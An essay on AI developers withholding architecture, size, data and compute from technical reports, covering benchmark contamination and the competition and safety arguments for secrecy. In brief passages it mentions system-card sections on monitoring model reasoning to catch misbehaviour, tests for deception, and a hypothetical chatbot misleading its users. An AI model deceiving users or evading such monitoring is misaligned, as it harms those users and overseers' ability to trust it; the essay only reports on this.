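# Are AI "technical reports" that withhold model size, data and compute legitimate science?

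## What did the GPT-4 report leave out, and how common is that now?

When a company releases a new AI language model, it usually publishes a document about it. Some are technical reports, in which a developer describes its own model, usually without peer review. Others are model cards, which cover a model's uses, test results and risks, or system cards, which also cover the product around the model. A few years ago the leading companies used such documents to explain how they had built a model, but now they mostly use them to report its test results and what they did to make it safe. OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 is the best-known example of this change, and researchers have argued ever since about whether such a document counts as science.

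Researchers who submit a paper to a journal or conference have to satisfy a few expert reviewers, who can ask for missing details, demand another experiment or reject the paper. A company decides what goes into its technical report and posts it without that review. This alone doesn't settle much about whether the report is legitimate science, since reviewers miss plenty and machine learning researchers read each other's unreviewed papers every day. But it does mean that no outsider could require the company to add missing facts before publication.

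### Four facts about a model

The dispute is mostly over four facts: a model's architecture, its size, its training data and its training compute.

A language model is a very large formula that takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next bit of text. The architecture is the form of that formula, meaning which calculations happen, in what order, and in how many layers. Most current models are variants of the Transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017, in which each bit of text draws information from the bits around it. The parameters are the adjustable numbers in the formula, and the model's size is the number of parameters. They start out random. Training runs an enormous amount of text, called the training data, through the model and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. Engineers count the data in tokens, which are words or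 fragments of words. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in FLOP.

These facts hang together. For an ordinary Transformer, engineers use a rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. Each token takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate the correction. Readers can therefore estimate the compute from the parameter and token counts, so a developer who wants to keep it secret has to withhold at least one of them.

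### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

OpenAI used to publish all of this. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, a Transformer with 175 billion parameters in 96 layers, and seven smaller versions, the smallest with 125 million parameters. A table lists the dimensions, batch size and learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters) of all eight. Each version trained on 300 billion tokens. The rule of thumb puts GPT-3's training compute at about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, but readers didn't have to estimate it, because the paper reports training compute in a chart and an appendix.

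Brown and colleagues listed the training data in a table. Filtered pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, made up 410 billion tokens and 60% of the training mix. A second collection of web pages supplied 22%, two collections of books 8% each, and Wikipedia 3%. They also listed how often the model went through each source, such as 3.4 times for Wikipedia and less than half of one pass for Common Crawl. They disclosed that they had tried to remove test questions from the training data, but a bug let some through. Retraining the model would have cost too much, so they included a section measuring how the error affected their results.

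The GPT-3 paper did not disclose everything. It identified two book collections only as "Books1" and "Books2", without listing their contents, and nobody outside OpenAI could have rebuilt GPT-3 exactly. Outsiders could still build something close to it, as Meta's researchers did in 2022 with OPT-175B, a model of the same size.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) covers the same matters in one paragraph. It describes GPT-4 as a "Transformer-style model" trained on public data, such as text from the internet, and on data licensed from others. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and further training pushes it toward the kind they prefer. In the sentence at the center of the debate, OpenAI cites "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models as its reason for disclosing nothing more about GPT-4's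 size and architecture, the chips and compute it used, or how it put together the data and trained the model.

The report's list of withheld details ends with "or similar", which leaves it open. OpenAI said it planned to give more technical details to additional third parties, who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against "the scientific value of further transparency". It therefore acknowledged that the missing details had scientific value, but proposed to share them with people it chose itself.

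One chart shows what this does to a result. OpenAI's engineers wanted to know in advance how good GPT-4 would be. They trained much smaller models by the same method and fitted a curve to them:

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

L is the final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, and c is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. The engineers fitted the curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and it predicted GPT-4's actual loss very closely. But the graph shows each model's compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, which the report doesn't disclose. Readers can therefore see that the prediction worked, but they can't apply the curve to their own models.

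The report includes extensive test results, with 34 rows of exam scores ranging from a simulated bar exam (around the top 10% of test takers) to three levels of sommelier theory. It also discloses a few facts about the training data. OpenAI says it included part of the training set of GSM-8K, a benchmark of school mathematics questions. It also found that portions of another benchmark, BIG-bench, had been included by accident, and dropped that benchmark from the results. These disclosures are useful, but readers can't check them without the data.

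### Reports and cards since then

Within two months, Google was also withholding details about its models. In 2022 its researchers had published the size of PaLM, 540 billion parameters, but in the May 2023 technical report on its successor, PaLM 2, Google stated that it was withholding details of size and architecture. It did disclose, without giving figures, that the largest PaLM 2 was significantly smaller than the largest PaLM and took more compute to train. The first Gemini report, that December, gives parameter counts for the two smallest versions, meant for phones (1.8 billion and 3.25 billion), but not for the bigger versions that people compared with GPT-4. Google named the chips and the kinds of data it had used, but gave no token count or compute total.

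By 2025 Google DeepMind was at least naming the type of architecture. Its card for Gemini 2.5 Flash describes a sparse mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters, so a model can be very large without costing as much to run. The card gives neither the total number of parameters nor the number active for any one token. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) promised more "essential information" than earlier cards, including on the training dataset, so the trend hasn't been entirely toward less disclosure. But the company still describes its cards as "simple, structured overviews" on its index page, *Model cards*, which lists the Gemini 4 Argon card as updated on 13 October 2026.

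The other two companies' cards are complex, but Anthropic's describe training only briefly. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are one model with two sets of safeguards. The system card is 319 pages long, according to Willison (2026), *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Near the front, Anthropic briefly describes the training data as a "proprietary mix" of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic (AI-generated) data. DeepLearning.AI, an education company, listed parameter count, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed in *Behold Mythos!* (2026). The Claude Opus 5 card gives training a similarly small share, with data and process on page 10 alongside notes on crowd workers and usage policy. In November Anthropic announced upgrades to Fable and Mythos in *Introducing Claude Fable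 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews these cards section by section, headed his review of the new card's opening part "The Usual Model Training Summary" in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

OpenAI's system cards cover training data in similar ways. *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2025), which introduced GPT-5.2, begins a sentence on training data by likening the model to OpenAI's other models. *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) has a section on data and training that starts on page 6, and the next section starts on page 7. It spends about 27 pages on monitorability, or how well people can follow a model's reasoning to catch misbehaviour. *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 17 November 2026) again lists a single section on data and training in its contents, among many on biological risk, cyberattacks, self-improvement and safeguards.

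At least some of those pages have substance. The GPT-3 paper has about five pages on misuse, bias and energy use, and nothing like a modern test for deception. Companies now publish far more than they used to about what a model does, even though they disclose much less about how they made it.

The EU's AI Act has led to slightly more disclosure about training data by requiring developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of it on a standard form. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows how limited this disclosure can be. The form offers three ranges for the amount of text, which are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. OpenAI ticked the last. The middle range is wide enough to include both GPT-3 and a model trained on a hundredth as much text. Common Crawl is the only dataset OpenAI names. In the space for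 the most relevant domain names, OpenAI lists only kinds of site, such as patent repositories and government resources.

The summary still contains some definite facts. OpenAI's web crawling ran from about March 2013 to May 2026. The company trained the model partly on data from people's use of products like ChatGPT, subject to their privacy settings, and partly on synthetic data from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. This is much more than OpenAI revealed about GPT-4's data, though Brown and colleagues gave far more detail in a single table. The summary also applies to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", which presumably includes GPT-6.2 Astra.

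The other developers fill in the form too. Anthropic published a *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin gave a C to Google's summary for Gemma 4, a model whose parameters anyone can download. The main reason was that Google gave high-level descriptions where the form calls for detail. AIAL also noticed that the text barely differs from Google's summary for Gemini 3 Pro, so it can't contain much detail about either model.

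| Document | Architecture | Size | Training data | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 paper (2020) | Transformer, with full dimensions | 175 billion parameters | Five sources, with token counts and shares | Chart and appendix |
| GPT-4 report (2023) | "Transformer-style" | None | Public and licensed data | Only relative to GPT-4 |
| First Gemini report (2023) | Transformer, few details | Two smallest versions only | Kinds of data | Chips named, no total |
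| Gemini 2.5 Flash card (2025) | Sparse mixture of experts | None | Kinds of data | Chips named, no total |
| Claude Fable 5 card (June 2026) | None | None | "Proprietary mix" | None |
| GPT-6 Astra EU summary (September 2026) | None | None | Over 10 trillion text tokens, one dataset named | None |

Late in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic did begin to publish a few figures they used to keep secret, on training loss among other things.

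### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The broadest count comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a group of academics, mostly at American universities, has used to score AI developers since 2023. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), has 100 yes-or-no questions, and a company gets a point for each one on which it has disclosed enough. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model, including 29 about data or compute. The rest cover the model itself and what happens after release. The researchers ask each company to submit a report on its own practices, look for the information themselves if it won't, and let it respond before the scores become final.

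The index's average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. Data and compute were among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Six companies, including OpenAI and Google, scored zero for basic information about the model.

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that big companies want to avoid ranking embarrassingly low but see no benefit in ranking very high. Letting people download a model doesn't guarantee a high score, since DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all do this and averaged 30. IBM's score makes it hard to argue that disclosing these things would put a company out of business, although IBM isn't competing to build the most capable model.

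Some of the fall from 58 to 40 surely comes from changes in the scoring rather than in what companies disclose. The researchers rewrote the indicators for 2025 and made them harder. For instance, twelve indicators now cover how a company acquired its data, including the top five sources of each type. The researchers also scored some companies for the first time, including xAI.

The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% (seven of 23) in 2025. Much of the rise in scores in 2024 came from these reports, in which companies revealed new information on 16.6 indicators on average. So a company that stops submitting a report will lose points even if it changes nothing else, though declining to submit one is also a choice about transparency.

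These doubts do little to weaken two pieces of evidence. First, among the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023, but last and second-to-last in 2025. Harder questions would lower every company's score, but they wouldn't obviously reverse the ranking. Second, some companies stopped disclosing information they had previously published. In 2024 AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed that training its model had taken 6 × 10²³ FLOP, along with the energy used and the carbon emitted. In 2025 it disclosed none of these, and still ranked among the top three companies.

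None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests on which it reported scores.

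## What can be learned from a model whose making is secret?

Ben Schmidt, vice president of information design at the data company Nomic, tweeted on the day of GPT-4's release that OpenAI was disclosing "*nothing* about the contents of their training set", according to Silicon Republic. Other researchers soon joined in, some objecting to how OpenAI had behaved and others questioning what readers could conclude from its report. These complaints need separate answers because a company can behave badly and still publish something true.

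### The objections of March 2023

Many of the early reactions appear in Vice's *OpenAI's GPT-4 Is Closed Source and Shrouded in Secrecy* (2023). Schmidt argued that people need the training data to learn a model's biases and decide where to avoid using it. Schmidt also doubted that competition and safety were OpenAI's only motives, because secrecy makes it harder for artists and writers to find out that a company has used their work, and to sue. Sasha Luccioni, a research scientist at Hugging Face, which provides open-source AI tools, found it hard to rely on results that she couldn't verify or replicate. She also wanted OpenAI to disclose the emissions from training and the hours that human raters worked.

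William Falcon, chief executive of the software company Lightning AI, said OpenAI's paper was masquerading as research. He thought it fair for a company to stop competitors from copying its model, but asked how other researchers were supposed to suggest fixes when the model went wrong. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, thought even the name "technical report" was misleading because the paper had no technical details. That's slightly unfair, since the appendices give plenty of technical details about the exams, including prompts, sampling settings and scoring rules, though the paper gives very few about the model.

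Schmidt's point about bias is also too strong, because researchers can find biases by asking a model questions, as they did with anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3. But Rogers (2023), in *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines*, expected companies to patch the particular answers that researchers complained about, while the stereotypes stayed in the model and came out in other ways. Outsiders who can see neither the patch nor the data will struggle to tell whether the company has fixed the problem or hidden it.

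### Closed models as baselines

Anna Rogers, a language researcher at the IT University of Copenhagen, wrote that post with help from nine colleagues, including Luccioni. It is mainly about baselines, the existing models that researchers compare a new method with to show that it works. After GPT-4 came out, researchers had to expect reviewers to ask why a paper didn't use it as a baseline. Rogers proposed a rule: "That which is not open and reasonably reproducible cannot be considered a requisite baseline." She defined an open model as one that anyone can download, run offline and pass on, with documented training data for each version. A model is reasonably reproducible if someone with the published code and data and enough computing power could build roughly the same one, even if that would take a supercomputer.

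Suppose a researcher modifies the Transformer and the new model beats GPT-4 at some task. To credit the modification, the researcher has to know that GPT-4 doesn't already use something similar and that neither model trained on the test questions. The researcher also has to rule out differences in size, data and settings, or a lucky random start. Nobody outside OpenAI knows any of this about GPT-4, so the comparison can't show whether the modification helped.

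Testing a closed model can also ruin the test, because researchers have to send their questions to the company, which may keep them and train on them. Since March 2023, OpenAI's default policy has been not to train on data that developers send through its API, but this didn't cover earlier submissions, and ChatGPT had different rules. Rogers pointed out that one careless researcher can spoil a public benchmark for everyone.

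One objection is that leaving out a closed model misleads readers if it is clearly better than everything else. Rogers answers that authors should claim only to have improved on the best open model, which seems right. But she goes too far in writing that closed models "cannot be meaningfully studied". The same post calls independent analysis of commercial systems "strictly necessary" on ethical grounds, and it's hard to see how both can be true. The rule itself is more modest, since it only stops reviewers from demanding a comparison with closed models.

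ACL Rolling Review, which handles peer review for the main conferences on language processing, now similarly tells reviewers that asking for a comparison with a closed model is reasonable only if the comparison bears directly on the authors' claims. It cites contamination and the general lack of information as reasons. Authors who claim to beat every available system can still expect reviewers to ask about the closed ones.

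### Contamination

Contamination means that test questions or their answers are in a model's training data. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raised this problem for GPT-4's exam scores in *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, a post on their blog AI Snake Oil. The programmer Horace He had found that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy pre-2021 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest website, but none of ten recent easy ones. GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021. Narayanan and Kapoor tried easy problems from different times in 2021 and found that GPT-4 regularly solved those from before 5 September but none from after 12 September. Contest problems don't all get harder in one week, so it must have been at least partly recalling solutions. Given only a problem's title, GPT-4 also produced a link to the contest it came from, without internet access.

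Narayanan and Kapoor say that the Codeforces score in OpenAI's report was accurate. OpenAI had used recent contests, and GPT-4's rating on them was below the 5th percentile. They also thought OpenAI's collaborators had probably prepared a new bar exam. The experiment shows that GPT-4 could pass a test from memory, which is a reason to doubt its scores on older public questions.

OpenAI checked whether the exam questions had appeared in GPT-4's training data. Its engineers removed the spaces and symbols from each question, picked three random 50-character strings from it, and searched for them in the training data. If any string turned up, they counted the question as contaminated and recalculated the score without it. They flagged 39% of the questions on the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and excluding those questions raised GPT-4's estimated score from 163 to 169. Scores rose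 on some exams and fell on others, and OpenAI concluded that contamination had little effect.

Narayanan and Kapoor called this method brittle because it would miss a copy of a question with the names and numbers changed. That weakens the LSAT comparison too, because if reworded copies of the other questions were in the training data, OpenAI was comparing one contaminated set with another. A better search might well have confirmed OpenAI's conclusion, but only OpenAI could run it. Outsiders can instead write new questions or use paywalled ones, as Microsoft and OpenAI did when testing GPT-4 on medical licensing questions.

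By 2026 contamination had helped spoil SWE-bench Verified, one of the industry's main coding tests. It consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects, and the model has to change the code so that it passes tests the model can't see. In February, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explained why the company had stopped reporting scores on it. One reason, unrelated to secrecy, was that many of the problems were faulty. OpenAI's engineers audited 138 problems that its o3 model often failed and found serious faults in 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark), such as tests that required a function name not given in the problem.

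The other reason was contamination. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models over 15 turns and draw out what they had memorised. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced the original fix or exact wording for some problems. Gemini did so from a problem's ID alone, down to the line numbers. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had trained on. It recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, but later estimated in a second audit that about 30% of that test's tasks were broken.

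OpenAI presumably couldn't see Anthropic's or Google's training data, yet it found their models reciting test answers. So outsiders can sometimes prove contamination from a model's output. Proving its absence is much harder, because a model that doesn't recite an answer may still have learned from it.

### Which conclusions a closed model supports

In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) distinguish research by what it aims to find out. Evaluation measures what a model does, comparison does this for several models, and interpretability seeks to explain why a model behaves as it does. The paper describes three problems that closed models create for this work.

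Researchers who publish a finding about a model assume that others will be able to use the same model, but companies update closed models, sometimes without an announcement, and withdraw old ones. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether numbers were prime. Performance varied by up to 60% between versions, and many people took this as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that a change in behaviour isn't a loss of capability. Every number in the test was prime, and GPT-4 had gone from nearly always answering "prime" to nearly always answering the opposite. Neither version could really do the task. But a paper on GPT-4's behaviour in March would still have been wrong by June, and nobody can repeat the GPT-3.5 half of the experiment, because OpenAI has withdrawn both versions of that model. A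 company could fix most of this by letting researchers choose an exact version and promising to keep it available, but Michaelov and colleagues knew of none that does.

A chatbot is usually more than a language model. The company may add hidden instructions, filters, web search or a calculator, and outsiders see only the combined result. If the product is good at arithmetic, researchers can't tell whether the language model learned arithmetic or the software passed the sum to a calculator. They can still evaluate the product as a whole, as long as they don't try to explain its results.

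Closed services mostly return only text, without the probabilities the model gave each possible next token. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of a camper who forgets her pillow and fills an old sweater with something instead. Researchers can test a model's grasp of the physical world by checking whether it gives "leaves" a higher probability than "water". They can't make that comparison if they see only the model's first choice, which may be neither word. Asking the model to state its probabilities doesn't help much, because the stated numbers may not match the real ones.

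Researchers usually can't tell from a finished model's weights alone when it learned something or from which text. To study how training produces behaviour, Stella Biderman and colleagues at EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, released the Pythia models with their training data and copies saved throughout training.

Michaelov and colleagues summarise their conclusions in a table, which looks roughly like this:

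| What the researcher wants | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that some system can do a task | Yes | Yes |
| A candidate solution that people can verify | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation | Only in principle, after solving versioning | Yes |
| Comparison | Only in principle, after solving versioning and credit assignment | Yes |
| Explanation from behaviour | Only in principle, after solving all three problems | Yes |
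| Explanation from internal mechanisms | No | Sometimes, but may need data or training code |

The last column is slightly too favourable. Michaelov and colleagues warn that an unknown overlap between training and test data can badly distort results, and many open-weight models come without their training data. A researcher who downloads one has a fixed version and all its probabilities, but still may not know whether it memorised the test. Rogers's stricter definition handles this problem better because it requires documented training data.

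### Sorting the GPT-4 report's claims

Some claims in OpenAI's own report meet these standards much better than others. Outsiders could partly recheck the test scores, because anyone could pay to use GPT-4 and give it an exam. Eric Martínez, a researcher at MIT, did this with the multiple-choice part of the bar exam in *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*. Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are, made no significant difference, but showing the model worked examples did. More damagingly, OpenAI's "top 10%" may have been relative to people who had already failed the exam at least once, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Did OpenAI's GPT-4 really pass the bar exam?* (2024). Martínez found this serious weakness in the report's best-known number without knowing GPT-4's size or training data, and full disclosure of those facts wouldn't have revealed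 it.

An exact recheck was never possible, because the scores in OpenAI's table come from at least three versions of GPT-4. OpenAI ran the multiple-choice questions on a version from 1 March 2023, the written questions on an unfinished version from 23 February, and a biology olympiad on one from December 2022.

Outsiders can only partly check OpenAI's claim to have predicted GPT-4's final loss from far smaller models. The chart gives compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, but readers can still judge the shape of the curve, because rescaling compute (C) in the formula L(C) = aCᵇ + c changes a but not b or c. They can't repeat the measurement, because OpenAI measured loss on its own private code and published neither that code nor the smaller models.

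OpenAI made a similar prediction for HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute:

−E[log(pass rate)] = α × C⁻ᵏ

E is the average over the problems, and α and k are positive constants. In words, the average of the negative log of the pass rate falls as a power of compute. OpenAI sorted all but the 15 hardest problems into six groups by difficulty, and says it registered its predictions before training ended. The predictions were accurate for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest. It counts in OpenAI's favour that it reported this error. The overall claim is also plausible, because researchers had already published similar curves for other models. But readers have to take OpenAI's word for when it made the predictions and what it knew at the time.

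Withholding these details makes it especially hard to explain why GPT-4 improved. OpenAI wrote that the model's exam ability seemed to come mainly from pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, rather than from later training on human ratings. As evidence, it reported that the model averaged 73.7% on multiple-choice questions before the later training and 74.0% after it. Scores on individual exams changed much more, with microeconomics falling from 90% to 77% and a mathematics contest rising from 20% to 32%, though some of these exams had only 25 or 30 questions. Even if the average is right, it shows only which stage of training mattered. GPT-4 could have improved because it was bigger, had a better architecture, or trained on more text that resembled exams, and the report gives no way to tell which.

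The same difficulty appears on a smaller scale with the mathematics benchmark GSM-8K, because OpenAI trained GPT-4 on some of its practice problems. GPT-4 scored 92.0%, compared with 57.1% for its predecessor, GPT-3.5. OpenAI advised readers to treat the score as something between general ability and training for that test. That advice is honest, but nobody outside the company can work out how much of the 35-point gain came from the practice problems.

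### Answers that people can check for themselves

Some results don't depend on knowing a model's size, data or compute. If a closed model does something once, that shows a machine can do it, even if the company withdraws the model a month later. Research on harm can also be useful without these details. When researchers document that a popular chatbot has misled its users, the finding matters to those users whether or not it holds for other models.

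The strongest examples come from mathematics in 2026. On 8 September OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. A computer program has checked every logical step. Mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem they care about, but they can do that and accept the theorem without trusting OpenAI or knowing anything about the model.

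The origin of the idea is disputed. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of their unpublished work, according to *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (Live Science, 2026). *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof* (Voss, 2026) reports that Buckmaster and Alpöge had developed related work partly with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and say this may have influenced the AI's output. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies any ties to other research. OpenAI says it never saw the unpublished work and that Buckmaster's prompts to Codex in the preceding two months couldn't have influenced its model.

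Both accounts are compatible with the published proof. The dispute doesn't affect whether the theorem is true, but it matters a great deal to anyone who cites the proof as evidence that AI can come up with new mathematical ideas on its own. Buckmaster's worry is plausible, since OpenAI has disclosed that it trained GPT-6 Astra partly on data from people's use of its products. That doesn't show that Buckmaster's prompts were included, and if OpenAI finished training the model before Buckmaster entered them, its denial is correct as far as training goes. Only OpenAI has the records to show whether it did. Even a complete list of the training data wouldn't show whether OpenAI's researchers had heard about the method from other people and pointed the model towards it.

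## Do competition and safety justify withholding the details?

In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI gave competition and safety as its reasons for secrecy, without indicating which mattered more. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told Fortune that the main reason was that "it is simply a competitive environment", and OpenAI didn't want rivals to replicate its work quickly (Kahn, 2023, *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe’*). He said safety would become an important reason later, when models could easily do serious harm.

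Sutskever likewise told James Vincent of The Verge that GPT-4 had taken almost everyone at OpenAI a long time to build, that many other companies wanted to build something like it, and that safety was not yet as big a reason as competition for withholding details. When Vincent asked why OpenAI had changed its mind about sharing research, Sutskever replied, "We were wrong," and predicted that within a few years everyone would see that open-sourcing powerful AI was unwise.

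So by the account of OpenAI's chief scientist, safety explained little of the secrecy about GPT-4 itself. OpenAI could reply that it had to stop publishing before models became dangerous, because much of what goes into one model also goes into the next. That's reasonable, but it depends on a forecast that later models will be dangerous.

### Competition, safety and copyright

Competition is an ordinary reason for a company to keep a secret. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, and nobody expects a company to spend that much and then tell competitors like Google how to build the same model. But secrecy for this reason benefits OpenAI and its investors, and gives scientists no grounds for accepting a result that only OpenAI can check. Safety is different because if publishing a fact would endanger people, even the scientists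 who want it have a reason to go without it.

OpenAI's plan to consult third parties about this trade-off might have helped, but the GPT-4 report names none of them and sets no date. A company that chooses its own advisers and what they see is also still mostly making the decision itself.

Some critics, including Schmidt, suspect that OpenAI was also worried about copyright, though OpenAI hasn't given this as a reason. When Vincent raised legal liability, Sutskever answered that training data is a kind of technology, and that OpenAI keeps it secret for much the same reason it withholds the number of parameters.

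OpenAI had a strong legal reason to withhold details of its training data, regardless of any concern about safety. In June 2023 the novelists Paul Tremblay and Mona Awad sued OpenAI for training on their books. Their lawyers took the size of "Books2" from the GPT-3 paper's table of training data, estimated that it held about 294,000 titles, and argued that only pirate libraries offered that many. Two years later Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle with authors whose books it had downloaded from such libraries. These cases don't prove what OpenAI's motives were in March 2023, and copyright doesn't explain why it left out the parameter count or the compute.

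### The case for publishing less

The safety argument is older than GPT-4. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but held back the full model, fearing that people would use it for things like fake news. It released larger and larger versions over the next nine months, and finally the full one, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. But OpenAI had disclosed from the start that the full model had 1.5 billion parameters, so it apparently didn't think disclosing the size was dangerous.

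The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups, made six recommendations for publishing risky research in *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021). It wanted researchers to discuss the possible harms of their work in their papers, research leaders to think about harms earlier, and conferences to consider them in peer review. Most of this would add material to papers, and it offers little support for leaving out a parameter count.

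Toby Shevlane, then a researcher at Oxford, made a stronger case for control in *Structured Access* (2022). Once a developer puts a model's parameters online, anyone can copy them and strip out the safeguards, and the developer can't take them back. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers and lets people send requests can forbid some uses, watch for abuse and cut people off. Shevlane's proposal requires the developer to restrict what people do with the model and to stop them from getting around the restrictions by modifying or reverse engineering it. Secrecy about training methods helps with the second requirement, since anyone who can rebuild the model no longer needs permission to use it.

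Shevlane meant structured access as a way to give people access safely, including researchers who need to study a model closely. Companies have adopted its restrictions more fully than they have provided that access. A researcher who receives only text, from a version that may change next month, gets little of what structured access could offer.

In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published six days before GPT-4 came out, Anthropic wrote that it generally doesn't publish research on making models more capable because it doesn't want to speed up AI progress. Even well-meaning developers could build very powerful systems before anyone knows how to control them, and every published improvement brings that closer. OpenAI shared the concern. The system card attached to the GPT-4 report discusses "acceleration risk", and forecasters OpenAI recruited predicted that a further six-month delay and a quieter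 launch would reduce it.

I doubt anyone could tell from a company's behaviour whether it holds this view sincerely, because a company that cared only about profit would keep the same secrets. The argument could still be right, but launching a leading product also speeds up rivals by showing them what is possible and giving investors a reason to fund it, so withholding the details solves only part of the problem.

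### Which facts would help whom?

Shevlane and Allan Dafoe had earlier proposed, in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), asking before publication whether people who might misuse the knowledge would have got it anyway, whether they could do anything with it, and whether it would help defenders more. The answers differ considerably between parts of a model's recipe.

Companies have the best case for keeping their training methods secret. A rival that already has the chips could try a better reinforcement learning method almost immediately. It could do the same with a detailed data recipe, meaning the filters, the proportions and the method for generating synthetic data. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on building language models, gives "how much code to put in the training mix" as an example of the dull work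 that still produces gains.

A plain list of data sources would help a rival less, but publishing one also carries a risk. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could buy expired web addresses listed in a public dataset and put malicious content there for developers to download. For $60, they could have poisoned 0.01% of either of two large image collections. This is a good reason not to publish every address a company plans to crawl, but it doesn't justify withholding the share of the data that came from books.

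The parameter count would help a rival estimate what a model costs to run, and so how far its owner could cut prices. Total compute would help less, because a rival could use it to estimate roughly how much the company spent, but not to learn how to spend it well. If the figure were surprisingly low and the model's test score high, though, a rival would learn that a more efficient method exists and is worth looking for. A malicious user would gain almost nothing from either number, because such a person wants the model itself, or a way past its safeguards, and couldn't afford to train a copy.

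Safety is therefore a decent reason to withhold methods but a weak reason to withhold compute, and the GPT-4 report withholds both in the same sentence. In October 2026, Anthropic still called compute commercially sensitive, but less than two months later its chief science officer disclosed that most of that year's Claude models had used under 10²⁶ FLOP.

### METR's redacted assessment

A company that won't publish its evidence can show it to an outsider and let the outsider publish the conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced such an arrangement with METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models. METR would get access like an employee's. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, though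 AI companies give it free use of their models.

METR set out to measure whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any speed-up came from AI doing the research. Over about 11 weeks, it saw figures on pretraining, reinforcement learning and compute, saw test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed staff. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised by a rate of 1.3 or 3 times the old one, as Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

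Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), though METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on what was missing. According to the report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

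Readers can still follow one part of the argument. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and found that scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Brinsa reports that this figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks. Most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so the public figures don't settle how large the acceleration was. METR also relied on its finding that no bottleneck was likely to stop the acceleration, but readers can't check this because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

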